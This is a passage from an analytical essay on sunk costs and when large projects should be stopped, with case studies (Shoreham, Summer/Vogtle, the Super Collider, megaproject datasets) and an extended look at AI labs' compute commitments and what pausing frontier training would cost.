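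Researchers also usually have to reconstruct such cases afterwards. Mähring, Keil and colleagues (2008) explain in *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* that it is hard to follow troubled projects as they unfold or to get access to events that embarrass an organisation. They add that it becomes clear only slowly whether a project is doomed or has had a temporary setback. People interviewed after a $5.6bn loss know the outcome, and may remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

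New York State stopped Shoreham after LILCO had spent all the money needed to build it. A nuclear executive quoted by Arkes and Blumer expected that nobody sane would stop a plant once its builders had spent enough on it, and Shoreham is a counterexample.

### Who could make LILCO stop?

No single public body had both the power and the wish to close the plant. The NRC could have refused a licence on safety grounds but was inclined to grant one. Suffolk County could obstruct the plant but not close it. The Public Service Commission controlled LILCO's income, but bankrupting the island's electricity supplier would have been a drastic way to close the plant.

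Public opinion moved against LILCO. In September 1985 Hurricane Gloria cut off power across Long Island, and the company took nearly two weeks to fully restore it. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986. Opposition to Shoreham among Long Islanders rose from 43% in 1981 to 74% in 1986.

In July 1986 the state legislature created LIPA and authorised it to close Shoreham. LIPA could also buy LILCO's shares, or take its assets by compulsory purchase, if that would not raise electricity prices. A panel had estimated in June that a public takeover could save customers about $3bn over 15 years, but LILCO's own study predicted that prices would be about 6% higher. In the spring of 1988 LIPA offered $8.75, then $10, then $12 a share, and LILCO's board rejected each offer. But compulsory purchase could have taken years, and analysts at the state's Department of Public Service warned that a takeover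 would require at least $8bn of tax-exempt bonds.

Governor Cuomo instead negotiated with LILCO, reaching a first agreement in 1988 and the final one in February 1989. LILCO promised never to operate Shoreham and to hand it to LIPA, which would dismantle it. In return, the state allowed higher electricity prices, committed to restoring the company's credit rating to investment grade and arranged to resolve some of the lawsuits against it. The settlement also turned the $4.2bn into a "regulatory asset", a right to collect money from future customers, so LILCO no longer needed to run the plant to get paid for it.

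The Public Service Commission approved the settlement in April 1989, the same month the NRC granted LILCO a licence to run Shoreham at full power. In June the company's directors and shareholders approved the settlement anyway, and so gave up the plant.

This sequence is the best evidence that the money mattered. The reactor and the risk of an accident had not changed, but closing the plant now offered LILCO a secure income instead of likely bankruptcy. Obstruction by the county and the state had kept the plant shut for six years without persuading LILCO to abandon it. Compensation alone was probably not enough either, since a company that expected to open the plant without trouble would have had little reason to negotiate. The shareholders may also have doubted that the licence would be much use while the county and the state remained hostile. Petitioners then challenged the commission's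 approval in court, according to the legal reporting service Leagle, but the closure went ahead.

LIPA took over the NRC licence in February 1992 and finished decontaminating the plant in 1994. The work cost $181.5m, under the $186m budget, although nobody in the United States had decommissioned a commercial nuclear plant before. The NRC ended the licence in May 1995.

### Who paid?

Customers paid most of the cost. LILCO raised its electricity prices six times between February 1989 and December 1993, by between 4% and 5.4% each time, for a total of about 31%. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average bill, or $424 for a household and $3,735 for a business. LILCO's customers were paying 18 cents per kilowatt-hour that summer, compared with a national average of 9.3 cents. They were also paying for the closure. LILCO reported $965m of decommissioning, closure and property costs, including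 $418m in taxes and payments in place of taxes.

Shareholders bore the $1.4bn that the Public Service Commission had disallowed. LILCO officials pointed out that shareholders had also gone five years without dividends, a loss the officials put at about $1bn. But the company could deduct more than $780m of the disallowed costs from its taxable income, which reduced the net loss. Many Long Islanders called the settlement a "sweetheart deal".

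The plant had almost no resale value. By April 1995 LIPA had sold about $873,000 of equipment, or 16 cents for every $1,000 spent on Shoreham, and was still trying to sell more. It considered converting the site to burn natural gas or using it as a terminal for ferries to Connecticut, but had done neither by 1996.

LIPA bought LILCO in 1998 and kept the liabilities left by Shoreham (Brattle Group, *Strategic Organizational Analysis*, 2011). Prices fell by 20% because a public authority paid less tax and could borrow more cheaply, according to Long Island Press (2011). But the same article reports complaints that the deal let shareholders and bondholders "off the hook" and left customers with the debt.

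The compensation therefore came from people who had not chosen to build the plant and had received no electricity from it. The $4.2bn was not entirely the cost of closing Shoreham, because LILCO would have charged its customers for building the plant even if it had opened, but they would then have had its electricity.

### Was closing it the mistake?

Supporters argued that the plant was safe and that abandoning it was the mistake. The NRC, whose job was to judge reactor safety, had licensed it for full power. LILCO also complained that Suffolk County had contributed to the delay by refusing to work on an acceptable evacuation plan and then saying that none was possible. Some later defenders of nuclear power add that Shoreham would have avoided about three million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

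The forward-looking rule gives this view considerable support. By 1989 LILCO had finished the plant and made it radioactive. Opening it would have required little new construction, and running it would only have postponed most of the clean-up. LILCO and the State Energy Office later said that Long Island would need no new generating capacity until 2005, but Shoreham could still have saved fuel at other power stations.

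The disagreement depends mainly on the chance and cost of an accident. Suppose that running the plant would have saved $100m a year after fuel and staff costs, and that a serious accident would have cost $50bn. Opening it would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of an accident was below 1 in 500 a year. If people could not have escaped and the cost was $200bn, the limit would have been 1 in 2,000. An engineer who trusted the NRC would probably have put the risk far below either figure and regarded the closure as a waste. Opponents had some reason to be less trusting, since the plant's backup diesel generators had failed in a test in 1983 and LILCO had handled the hurricane badly. Because the plant never went into service, there is no operating record to show which side was right.

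Most of the people who would have suffered in an accident also paid the electricity bills. If they were willing to pay more to avoid a small risk of disaster, closing the plant may have been reasonable. But pollsters asked whether they opposed Shoreham, not whether they would pay $424 a year to close it, and much of that $424 was for construction they would have had to pay for anyway.

If the supporters were right about safety, LILCO should have stopped in the 1970s, when it could still have avoided most of the cost, and the state was wrong to end the project in 1989, when almost none of the cost could be avoided.

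## Are large projects usually continued too long?

Concorde and Shoreham are famous because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often organisations persist too long. Suppose 100 companies each have the hypothetical plant with $100m left to pay, and each has just seen one failed trial. Each plant has a 57% chance of success, so all 100 companies are right to finish, but about 43 of the plants will turn out to be worthless. A researcher who studies only those 43 will find that the managers in every case received a warning and then spent another $100m. But the managers of the roughly 57 successful plants did the same. Choosing cases by how they ended, known as selection on the outcome, makes whatever the failures have in common look like a cause of failure.

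Hindsight also makes the failures look easier to foresee than they were. The opposite mistake, stopping too soon, is hard to detect because people almost never find out that an abandoned plant would have worked.

### What the large datasets measure

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford, has assembled some of the largest collections of data on large projects. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he reports that about one in ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits. He multiplies these rates to estimate that about one in a thousand meets all three. This assumes the three outcomes are independent, but he also argues that delays cause cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, so the true figure is probably higher. Preliminary results suggested that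 dams take 45% longer than planned on average.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared results with estimates for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. These are some of the averages:

| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.94 |

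Both figures were available for only 327 of the projects. The results are less bleak in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013), where 55% of projects went over budget and 44% came in under it, though the overruns averaged 41% and the underruns 14%.

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that extra benefits failed to make up for extra costs in 80% of cases. This weakens the defense of persistence that large projects usually bring more benefits than expected as well as higher costs. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them. Denmark's Great Belt bridge fits this idea, with costs 45% above the estimate and benefits 90% above it.

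All these comparisons start from the estimate at approval, so they mostly show that organisations start too many projects. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $100m and bring benefits of $150m. If it performs like the average rail project in the table, it will cost $140m and bring $99m, so nobody should have started it. But if the builders can salvage nothing, they should stop only before they have spent $41m, or 29% of the total, because after that finishing will cost less than the $99m of benefits. To say that they continued too long, we would need to know whether they could have learned the true figures by then, which the datasets don't record. Flyvbjerg quotes an evaluation of the Channel tunnel which concluded that Britain would have been better off without it. That could be true even if the builders were right to finish it.

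The datasets also leave out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that a project nobody carried out has no final cost to record. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) reports that the Dutch researchers considered only projects completed after 1980 and had to drop 83 of the 161 for lack of usable data. Flyvbjerg's claim that lock-in and escalation typically make it impossible to drop a megaproject therefore rests on case studies, which nobody has compared with a cancellation rate.

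An older list does include cancellations. *Major System Acquisitions From 1980 Through 1996* (1997), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, covers the Department of Energy's largest projects. Of the 80 projects, the department had completed 15 and terminated 31, and 34 were still going. It had spent more than $10bn on the terminated ones. This is only one department, which depends on Congress for money every year, and the totals don't show whether it stopped projects early enough. They do show that stopping large public projects is not rare everywhere.

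### Commitment before approval

The real decision to build may come before the formal one. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, studied two Dutch railways that both received formal approval in 1996. The Betuweroute carries freight from Rotterdam towards Germany, and the HSL-South is the Dutch part of a high-speed line to Brussels and Paris. They concluded that the government had passed the point of no return in 1992, when it began a formal planning procedure for each line. The choice of date makes a large difference to the overrun:

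| | Final cost | Overrun from 1992 estimate | Overrun from 1996 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.7bn | 65% | 13% |
| HSL-South | €7.2bn | 404% | 110% |

Construction of the Betuweroute, a new freight railway, had not begun in 1992, so money already spent on building can't explain the commitment to it. Cantarelli and colleagues point to the time politicians had spent on the project, international agreements and the fear of losing face. Officials had also started with a new railway as the solution and never fully considered whether barges could carry the freight.

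The evidence for a point of no return is weaker than the cost figures. Cantarelli and colleagues define lock-in as over-commitment to an inefficient project, which makes it harmful by definition. They looked for signs of it in two projects, without a comparison group, and a government building a good railway would show some of the same signs if it kept its promises to its neighbours. Cantarelli and colleagues also say that the government could still have withdrawn before construction started. But if they are right about the politics, a review at formal approval comes after ministers have made up their minds, even though nearly all the cost could still be avoided.

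Some sponsors use construction to commit funders to a project. Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who called the first budget for a civic project "really just a down payment". Brown advised starting to dig and making the hole so big that somebody would have to pay to fill it.

### Summer and Vogtle

The closest thing to an experiment on stopping took place in 2017. In 2012, utilities had received licences within weeks of each other to build a pair of Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina and another pair at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Both groups of owners relied on fixed-price contracts, but Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners then had to work out what finishing would cost them.

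South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), a subsidiary of SCANA, owned 55% of Summer, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper owned 45%. The project was about one-third complete in June, according to the Associated Press (2017). The owners saw Westinghouse's detailed cost and schedule data only after the bankruptcy. Santee Cooper then forecast from the data that its share would cost $11.4bn, and it had already spent $4.7bn. On 31 July Santee Cooper's board voted to suspend construction, which it expected to save its customers nearly $7bn, according to GroundBreak Carolinas' *Construction of V.C. Summer Units 2 and 3 Suspended* (2017). SCANA had considered finishing one reactor, but it could not find another partner and was more or less forced to cancel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction*.

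In Georgia, the main owner, Georgia Power, recommended carrying on. The state's Public Service Commission agreed unanimously in December 2017.

| | Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Spent at the decision | About $9bn | Roughly half the forecast total |
| Total cost forecast in 2017 | About $25bn | About $25bn |
| Forecast completion | 2024 | Late 2022 |
| Who decided | Santee Cooper's board, then SCE&G | State regulators, on Georgia Power's recommendation |
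| Result | Owners stopped work | Reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35bn |

Summer's spending figures come from the Congressional Research Service. The forecast total comes from the trade magazine ENR, which put the original estimate at $9.8bn.

On these forecasts, South Carolina's decision looks right. Santee Cooper's share of the reactors would have produced about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 5% interest, borrowing the remaining $6.7bn would have cost $335m a year, or 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, before Santee Cooper repaid any of the loan or paid for fuel and staff. Wholesale electricity in the region sold for about 3 cents, because gas was cheap. Santee Cooper would also have had to raise its prices by another 41% to finish both reactors.

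The same calculation for Vogtle, with about $12.5bn left to pay, gives interest of 3.5 cents. This was closer, but finishing was still hard to justify on cost alone. Georgia's regulators could reasonably have put some value on low-carbon electricity and protection against rising gas prices, and federal loan guarantees made borrowing cheaper. But they had good reason to doubt the cost forecast. If the remaining work had overrun by 36%, the average for power plants in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, the interest would have been nearly 5 cents. The remaining cost actually rose by about 80%.

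Both groups of owners had spent billions, so sunk costs alone can't explain why they chose differently. The owners of Summer had less reason to fear stopping. SCANA immediately asked state regulators to let it recover its costs from customers, with a return on the unrecovered balance, according to World Nuclear News' *SCE&G withdraws petition to scrap Summer project*. It also expected a tax deduction worth about $2bn for abandoning the project in 2017. Its subsidiary SCE&G later withdrew the petition, and in 2020 a former SCANA executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud related to the project.

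The Summer reactors may still open. Bloomberg Government's *Brookfield in Talks to Revive Abandoned South Carolina Project* (2025) attributed the renewed interest in nuclear power to surging demand for electricity. In October 2025 Santee Cooper, which had taken over SCE&G's share in 2018, chose the investment firm Brookfield to finish the reactors and negotiated a payment of $2.7bn. Brookfield now owns Westinghouse. The American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* notes that the old licences ended in 2019, so the partners must apply again. In mid-2026 Santee Cooper said that Brookfield had met its first milestones and would make a final investment decision in early 2028.

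This shows that the salvage value was higher than it looked. It doesn't make the 2017 decision a mistake, because nobody could have counted on such a buyer then. As with Pindyck's steel mill, the project stopped at a bad time to sell, and Santee Cooper did better by waiting eight years.

### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, with a 54-mile ring under Texas. Government auditors predicted in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (GAO, April 1992) that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help to pay. Eighteen months later the House of Representatives voted 283–143 to stop the project, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2bn.

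The Department of Energy estimated in 1987 that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost $5.3bn. By 1993 the estimate had more than doubled, and Rezendes told a congressional committee in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) that more than 80% of the work remained. The department had wanted $1.7bn from other countries but had received about $15m by late 1992. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) puts the cost of stopping at $568m, and Texas wanted another $539m back. Since finishing would cost about $9bn more and stopping about $1bn, finishing made sense only if the discoveries and other benefits were worth roughly $8bn.

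Cost was probably not the only reason Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. The American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993) also lists poor accounting and pressure to cut the budget deficit, and notes that the space station had many of the same problems but survived because it supported more jobs in more places. New members also contributed, as 81 of the 113 who voted opposed the collider. But if that count comes from the 283–143 vote, as seems likely, about 65% of the longer-serving members opposed it too, so Congress would have stopped the collider without the newcomers.

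This decision is harder to judge than the one on Summer, because nobody can put a dollar value on the physics. Some scientists in other fields had wanted the money for their own work but did not get it, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*. CERN's smaller Large Hadron Collider also had serious problems during construction, but it went on to find the Higgs boson.

### What the stopped projects had in common

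The Super Collider and Summer, like the American supersonic airliner, needed new money from people who did not run them. Congress voted on the collider's funds every year. SCE&G managed the construction at Summer but could not afford to continue without Santee Cooper.

All three projects also had large costs ahead. More than 80% of the Super Collider's cost and about two-thirds of Summer's remained, and the airliner's makers had not finished a prototype. Shoreham, by contrast, was already complete when LILCO gave it up.

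New figures also contributed to the decisions to stop. The owners of Summer stopped construction four months after Westinghouse's bankruptcy gave them access to its data, and the collider's opponents drew much of their case from GAO reports.

But listing what stopped projects have in common also selects on the outcome. Vogtle had an outside regulator, the same bankrupt contractor as Summer and roughly half its cost still ahead, and Georgia finished it. These conditions make stopping possible, but the people with the power to stop a project still have to use it. At Summer and the Super Collider, they did so mainly because of money, not danger to other people.

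## How much of the money in AI is sunk?

The AI build-out is somewhere between the Super Collider, which Congress stopped early, and Shoreham, which LILCO had finished. Companies have built a great deal, but much of the spending reported in headlines is for chips and data centres that do not exist yet. By stopping, companies could save only the money they have planned to spend but have not yet spent and do not already owe.

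Large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). Only part of that is sunk, because the owners could sell or rent out some of what they bought.

At the end of October, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to about $1.3tn of leases that had not started and $1.9tn of other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). JP Morgan Chase projected $5–7tn for new data centres between 2026 and 2030, so perhaps half of the expected building is only a plan, which a company can drop without paying anyone. This is a rough estimate, since the $3tn includes some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years, while the projection covers other companies too.

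### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its contracts first. Its amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9bn of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7bn is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, $451.6bn before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17bn.

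Very little of this is money Anthropic has already spent. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent only $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4bn of leases that had yet to begin. Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power, so how firmly it is committed depends almost entirely on the terms for ending those contracts.

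Those terms vary a lot. The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
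| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn by June 2033 | Only for a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn by 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Various, for Google-designed chips | Estimated $125–150bn, 2028–2031 | Amount depends on delivery, price and deployment |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2bn even if it uses none of the capacity they deliver. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Under the definition that ACCA and Transport Scotland use, this money is effectively sunk, although Anthropic has not yet paid most of it.

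Anthropic can, by contrast, end its SpaceXAI contracts early. SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, expects to supply about $3.1bn of computing a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the contracts would end by about the end of June 2027, and it would owe at most about $22bn from December onwards. It could therefore avoid most of the $120.5bn. SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the capacity.

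Both sides can agree to change a contract even if it has no exit clause. Anthropic and Google signed their hosting deal in March 2026 and were still amending it in October. Suppose Anthropic owes a supplier $10bn for computing in 2034 that it no longer wants, and the supplier would have to spend $8bn to provide it. The supplier's profit would be $2bn, so any cancellation fee between $2bn and $10bn would leave both better off. A supplier that could find another customer might accept less. For unbuilt capacity, the sunk part of the commitment may be closer to the supplier's lost profit than to the sum in the contract.

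The same example shows that a cost can be sunk for a lab without being sunk for society. If Anthropic paid the full $10bn and the supplier never bought the chips, Anthropic would lose $10bn, but $8bn of chips, electricity and labour would be free for other uses. At Shoreham, the cost was sunk for society but not for the utility.

### What the cloud companies owe

Google and Meta train their own frontier models, and the large cloud companies own much of the computing power that other labs rent. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares what these companies reported for 30 September 2026.

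| | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet started | What the purchase figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4bn | $130.5bn | Includes open orders; long-term deals at the maximum the contract allows |
| Meta | $454.5bn | $355.7bn | Only contracts it cannot cancel; variable deals at the minimum |
| Amazon | $254.4bn | $164.9bn | Leaves out orders it can generally cancel; variable deals at the minimum |
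| Microsoft | No total given | | |

Alphabet's total is more than three times Amazon's, but some of the difference comes from how the companies count. Amazon's and Meta's figures are closer to what they would owe if they stopped, while Alphabet's includes amounts it might never have to pay. Amazon's figure also covers energy, software and digital content, some of which it would need even without AI.

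Adding these figures to Anthropic's could count the same machines twice, once when Anthropic orders computing from Google and again when Google orders chips to provide it.

Alphabet's spending in 2026 illustrates all three categories. It had spent $132.0bn on property and equipment by the end of September. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that it would need to spend another $63–73bn in the last quarter to meet its plan for the year. Alphabet could in principle abandon that plan, but it had $213.4bn of purchase commitments due within 12 months, so much of what it might want to cut is already promised to suppliers. It also had $145.3bn of assets still under construction or assembly. The forward-looking rule will often favour finishing these, since a server hall earns nothing without servers, which may already be on order.

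Alphabet can pay these bills from advertising, at least for some time, whereas Anthropic has no other business. A company like Alphabet is therefore under less pressure to keep going, but if Guenzel's results for takeovers apply here, its easy access to money may make it more prone to the sunk-cost effect.

### Why the bills push a lab forward

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, but it expects its growth rate to decline over time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Much of Anthropic's computing bill would stay the same even if they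 did.

Past commitments can give a lab a sound financial reason not to pause, which is easy to mistake for a sunk-cost bias. Suppose a lab owes $50bn next year whether or not it pauses. The $50bn drops out of the comparison, just as K does in the forward-looking rule, but a pause may change the chance that the lab can pay it. If the lab will be worth $400bn provided it meets its bills and nothing otherwise, a pause that cuts the chance of meeting them from 95% to 90% has an expected cost of 5% of $400bn, or $20bn.

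A new chief executive who had opposed all the contracts would arrive at the same $20bn, because the commitments have this effect even if nobody feels responsible for them or wants to avoid waste. If the lab had instead spent the $50bn last year from its own cash and owed nothing, a pause would not endanger it in this way, though a biased chief executive might still find the pause harder to accept.

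The commitments also make training look cheap. Once a lab has to pay for the chips anyway, the only added costs of another training run are electricity, the researchers' time and the value of whatever else the chips could have done. The take-or-pay contract in the plant example had the same effect.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money, on terms that reward growth. Google agreed to provide up to $20bn more, but can defer funding that depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. Amazon's further $15bn becomes available in $5bn steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an offer from Broadcom, a chip company, of up to $42bn of notes to cover the rent on its chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed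 the whole $42bn at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65bn. A pause that slowed revenue could therefore cut off funding when the company needed it most.

Continuing can still be wrong, because the $20bn in the example is only the cost to the lab of pausing. Suppose the warning evidence implied a 3% chance of an accident that would do $1tn of damage to other people. The expected damage is $30bn, so the lab should pause, but pausing loses it $20bn if it would not have to pay for the damage. This is an externality, and the people running the lab may be reasoning well about their own interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors therefore have legal room to accept such a loss, though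 the company would still have to pay its bills.

### What could a lab use for something else?

Most of the chips that train AI models can also run finished models, and Anthropic has built software that moves work between four families of chips. Using training chips to run finished models would have been valuable in 2026. Anthropic reported that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning that customers wanted more than it could supply.

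What Anthropic paid for computing is the best evidence of the state of the rental market. Its SpaceXAI contracts show that a company with its own frontier lab will rent Nvidia chips to a competitor for billions of dollars a month. Anthropic also bought about $5bn of short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned a profit into a loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A lab that had paused training that summer and offered its chips for rent would easily have found a customer.

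Anthropic spent $8.9bn on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Stopping all research could therefore have more than tripled the computing available to customers. Some customers were waiting, but perhaps not enough to use all of it, and Anthropic would probably have had to lower its price. Alternatively, it could have let its short-term contracts lapse and used its own chips, freed from research, instead, which would have saved it up to $5bn a quarter.

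A used chip's value depends on how long it will stay useful, which people disagree about. The businessman Ricardo Semler puts the life of servers and networking equipment at three to six years in an opinion article, *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers* (Semler, 2026). Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom run for five years. The chips will usually still work after that, but newer ones do more with the same electricity, so a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by replacing the old ones. If chips lose value evenly, $10bn of them will be worth $3.3bn after two years if they last three years, and $6.7bn if they last six. A company that assumes six years when the chips last three will have them in its accounts at $6.7bn but could sell them for only half that, and a manager who compares a buyer's offer with the accounts will refuse a fair price.

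Buildings last longer but suit fewer users. Semler estimates that they last 30 to 60 years, compared with seven to 15 for the cooling and electrical systems. Five years ago a typical rack of servers drew 5–10 kilowatts, while AI racks now draw 100–250, so a building designed for one generation of chips may need expensive work to house another. Semler doubts that a remote data centre would make a good warehouse, and mentions a former AT&T communications bunker in Nebraska on sale for $7.95m. But only 1% of North American data-centre space was empty in 2026, so in the current market the next tenant would most likely be another AI company.

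Anthropic has kept some flexibility by committing to buildings early and buying the chips, which cost more, later. If it stopped before ordering the chips, it would avoid that cost, and the building could house another company's hardware. Its power contracts are harder to leave. Some run for 20 years with take-or-pay terms, and Anthropic bears the fuel cost without a cap. Whoever takes over a site can use its grid connection, but a gas plant that a developer built to supply one data centre has few other customers.

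Some leases are harder to leave than they look. Meta plans to rent a data centre in Louisiana, called Hyperion, for four years from 2029, and can stay for up to 20. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of it, and the venture raised about $27bn from bondholders to build it. Meta has guaranteed to cover any losses the bondholders suffer if it leaves early. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), a Chinese report of a Wall Street Journal analysis, adds that Meta discloses an initial lease commitment of about $12.3bn but records no liability for the guarantee, because it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

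Suppose Meta left in 2033, when the bondholders were still owed $22bn. If the site sold for $20bn, Meta would pay them $2bn. If it sold for $5bn, Meta would pay $17bn. In effect, Meta has promised the bondholders a resale price, and it will lose most if it leaves when other companies don't want data centres either.

The cost of training a model is entirely sunk, and the trained model has almost no resale value. But a lab that pauses training can still earn money from customers who use its existing models, and it can save a half-trained model and resume later. However, a model may never earn anything if the warning evidence suggests it is too dangerous to release.

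### One lab or all of them

All these estimates of salvage value assume that somebody else still wants the equipment. As with Pindyck's steel mill, that may not be true when the whole industry is in the same position.

Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing, 60 for training and research and 40 for serving customers. Customers spend $40bn a quarter on those 40 units, or $1bn per unit, and would spend the same total at any lower price. If one lab pauses training and offers its 5 units of training capacity to customers, the price falls by 11%, because the $40bn is now spread over 45 units. If every lab does so, the $40bn is spread over 100 units and the price falls by 60%.

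| | One lab pauses | Every lab pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Units serving customers | 45 | 100 |
| Price per unit | $0.89bn | $0.40bn |
| Earned by the redeployed units | $4.4bn from 5 units | $24bn from 60 units |
| Lost by units already serving customers | $4.4bn | $24bn |
| Extra income for the industry | None | None |

The lab that pauses alone recovers 89% of the old price for its 5 units, mostly at the expense of its competitors. When every lab pauses, the redeployed chips earn 40% of the old price, and the industry earns nothing extra from them. The chips' resale value would fall with the rental price, perhaps further if buyers expected the pause to last.

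The assumption that customers would spend the same total may be too pessimistic. Semler suggests that if computing became ten times cheaper, people might use a hundred times more of it and so spend ten times as much. But many businesses would need months to find uses for the extra computing. If an industry-wide halt also stopped companies from running their existing models, the chips would have almost no buyers.

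Finished models would lose more value if one lab paused than if every lab did. If one lab pauses, its rivals keep improving and its models lose customers. If every lab pauses, existing models keep their value for longer because no competitor overtakes them. An industry-wide pause would therefore hurt the owners of chips and buildings the most. It might even help a lab with a popular model, such as Anthropic, if that lab had few long contracts, but Anthropic has a great many.

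If a lab pauses training and rents its chips to a competitor that goes on training, it recovers most of the cost of the pause, but the competitor may develop the dangerous capability the pause was meant to prevent. The lab could instead serve its own customers, or rent only to companies that run finished models, which might earn less but avoid that problem.

### What a 90-day pause would cost

A hypothetical lab borrows $10bn at 8% interest to buy a cluster, a large group of connected chips, and expects it to last five years. Over 90 days, the chips lose about $493m in value and the lab owes $197m in interest. An executive arguing against a pause might say that leaving the cluster unused for that long would waste $690m.

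That is the wrong figure, because the chips would age and the interest would be due if the lab went on training. The cost of a pause is the value of the training the lab gives up, less what the cluster earns in some other use. Suppose that 90 days of training is worth $1.2bn to the lab, after paying $40m for electricity. These are some possible outcomes, again after paying for electricity:

| What the lab does with the cluster | Earned in 90 days | Cost of the pause |
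|---|---|---|
| Serves its own customers | $900m | $300m |
| Rents it out at short notice | $700m | $500m |
| Leaves it idle | Nothing | $1.2bn |

The $690m doesn't appear in the table. Adding it to the $1.2bn to get a cost of $1.89bn would count it wrongly, since the lab pays it in every row. With an industry-wide pause, the rental price might fall by 60%, as in the earlier example. Renting would then earn only about $256m after electricity, and the pause would cost $944m. (The $740m of rent before electricity becomes $296m.)

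The $1.2bn is also the easiest figure for people who want to continue to inflate, because it depends on how good the new model will be and how much customers will pay, and nobody outside the lab can check either. It should also fall after warning evidence. Before subtracting the cost of electricity, the training is worth $1.24bn. If the evidence means there is only a 60% chance that the lab can release the model, and an unreleased model is worth nothing, that falls to $744m on average, or $704m after the lab has paid the $40m for electricity. Renting out the cluster would then be only $4m worse than training, and serving customers would be $196m better. A lab that kept using $1.2bn after the warning would make the same mistake as the plant manager who put the chance of success at 80%.

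The table also counts the training as lost, which is too pessimistic for a pause with a clear end, because the lab can do the same training three months later. The lab does lose three months of the cluster's working life, but those months come at the end, when the chips are old and worth less. It also bears the cost of releasing the new model three months late. In a market where customers switch easily, that cost is probably the larger of the two, and it depends on whether rivals have paused as well.

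Chip lifetimes affect the answer less than one might expect. Ninety days is about 8% of a three-year life and 4% of a six-year life, so each day is worth more when the life is shorter. But a shorter life also raises the depreciation that the lab bears either way, and that figure tends to attract attention.

### When the cash runs out

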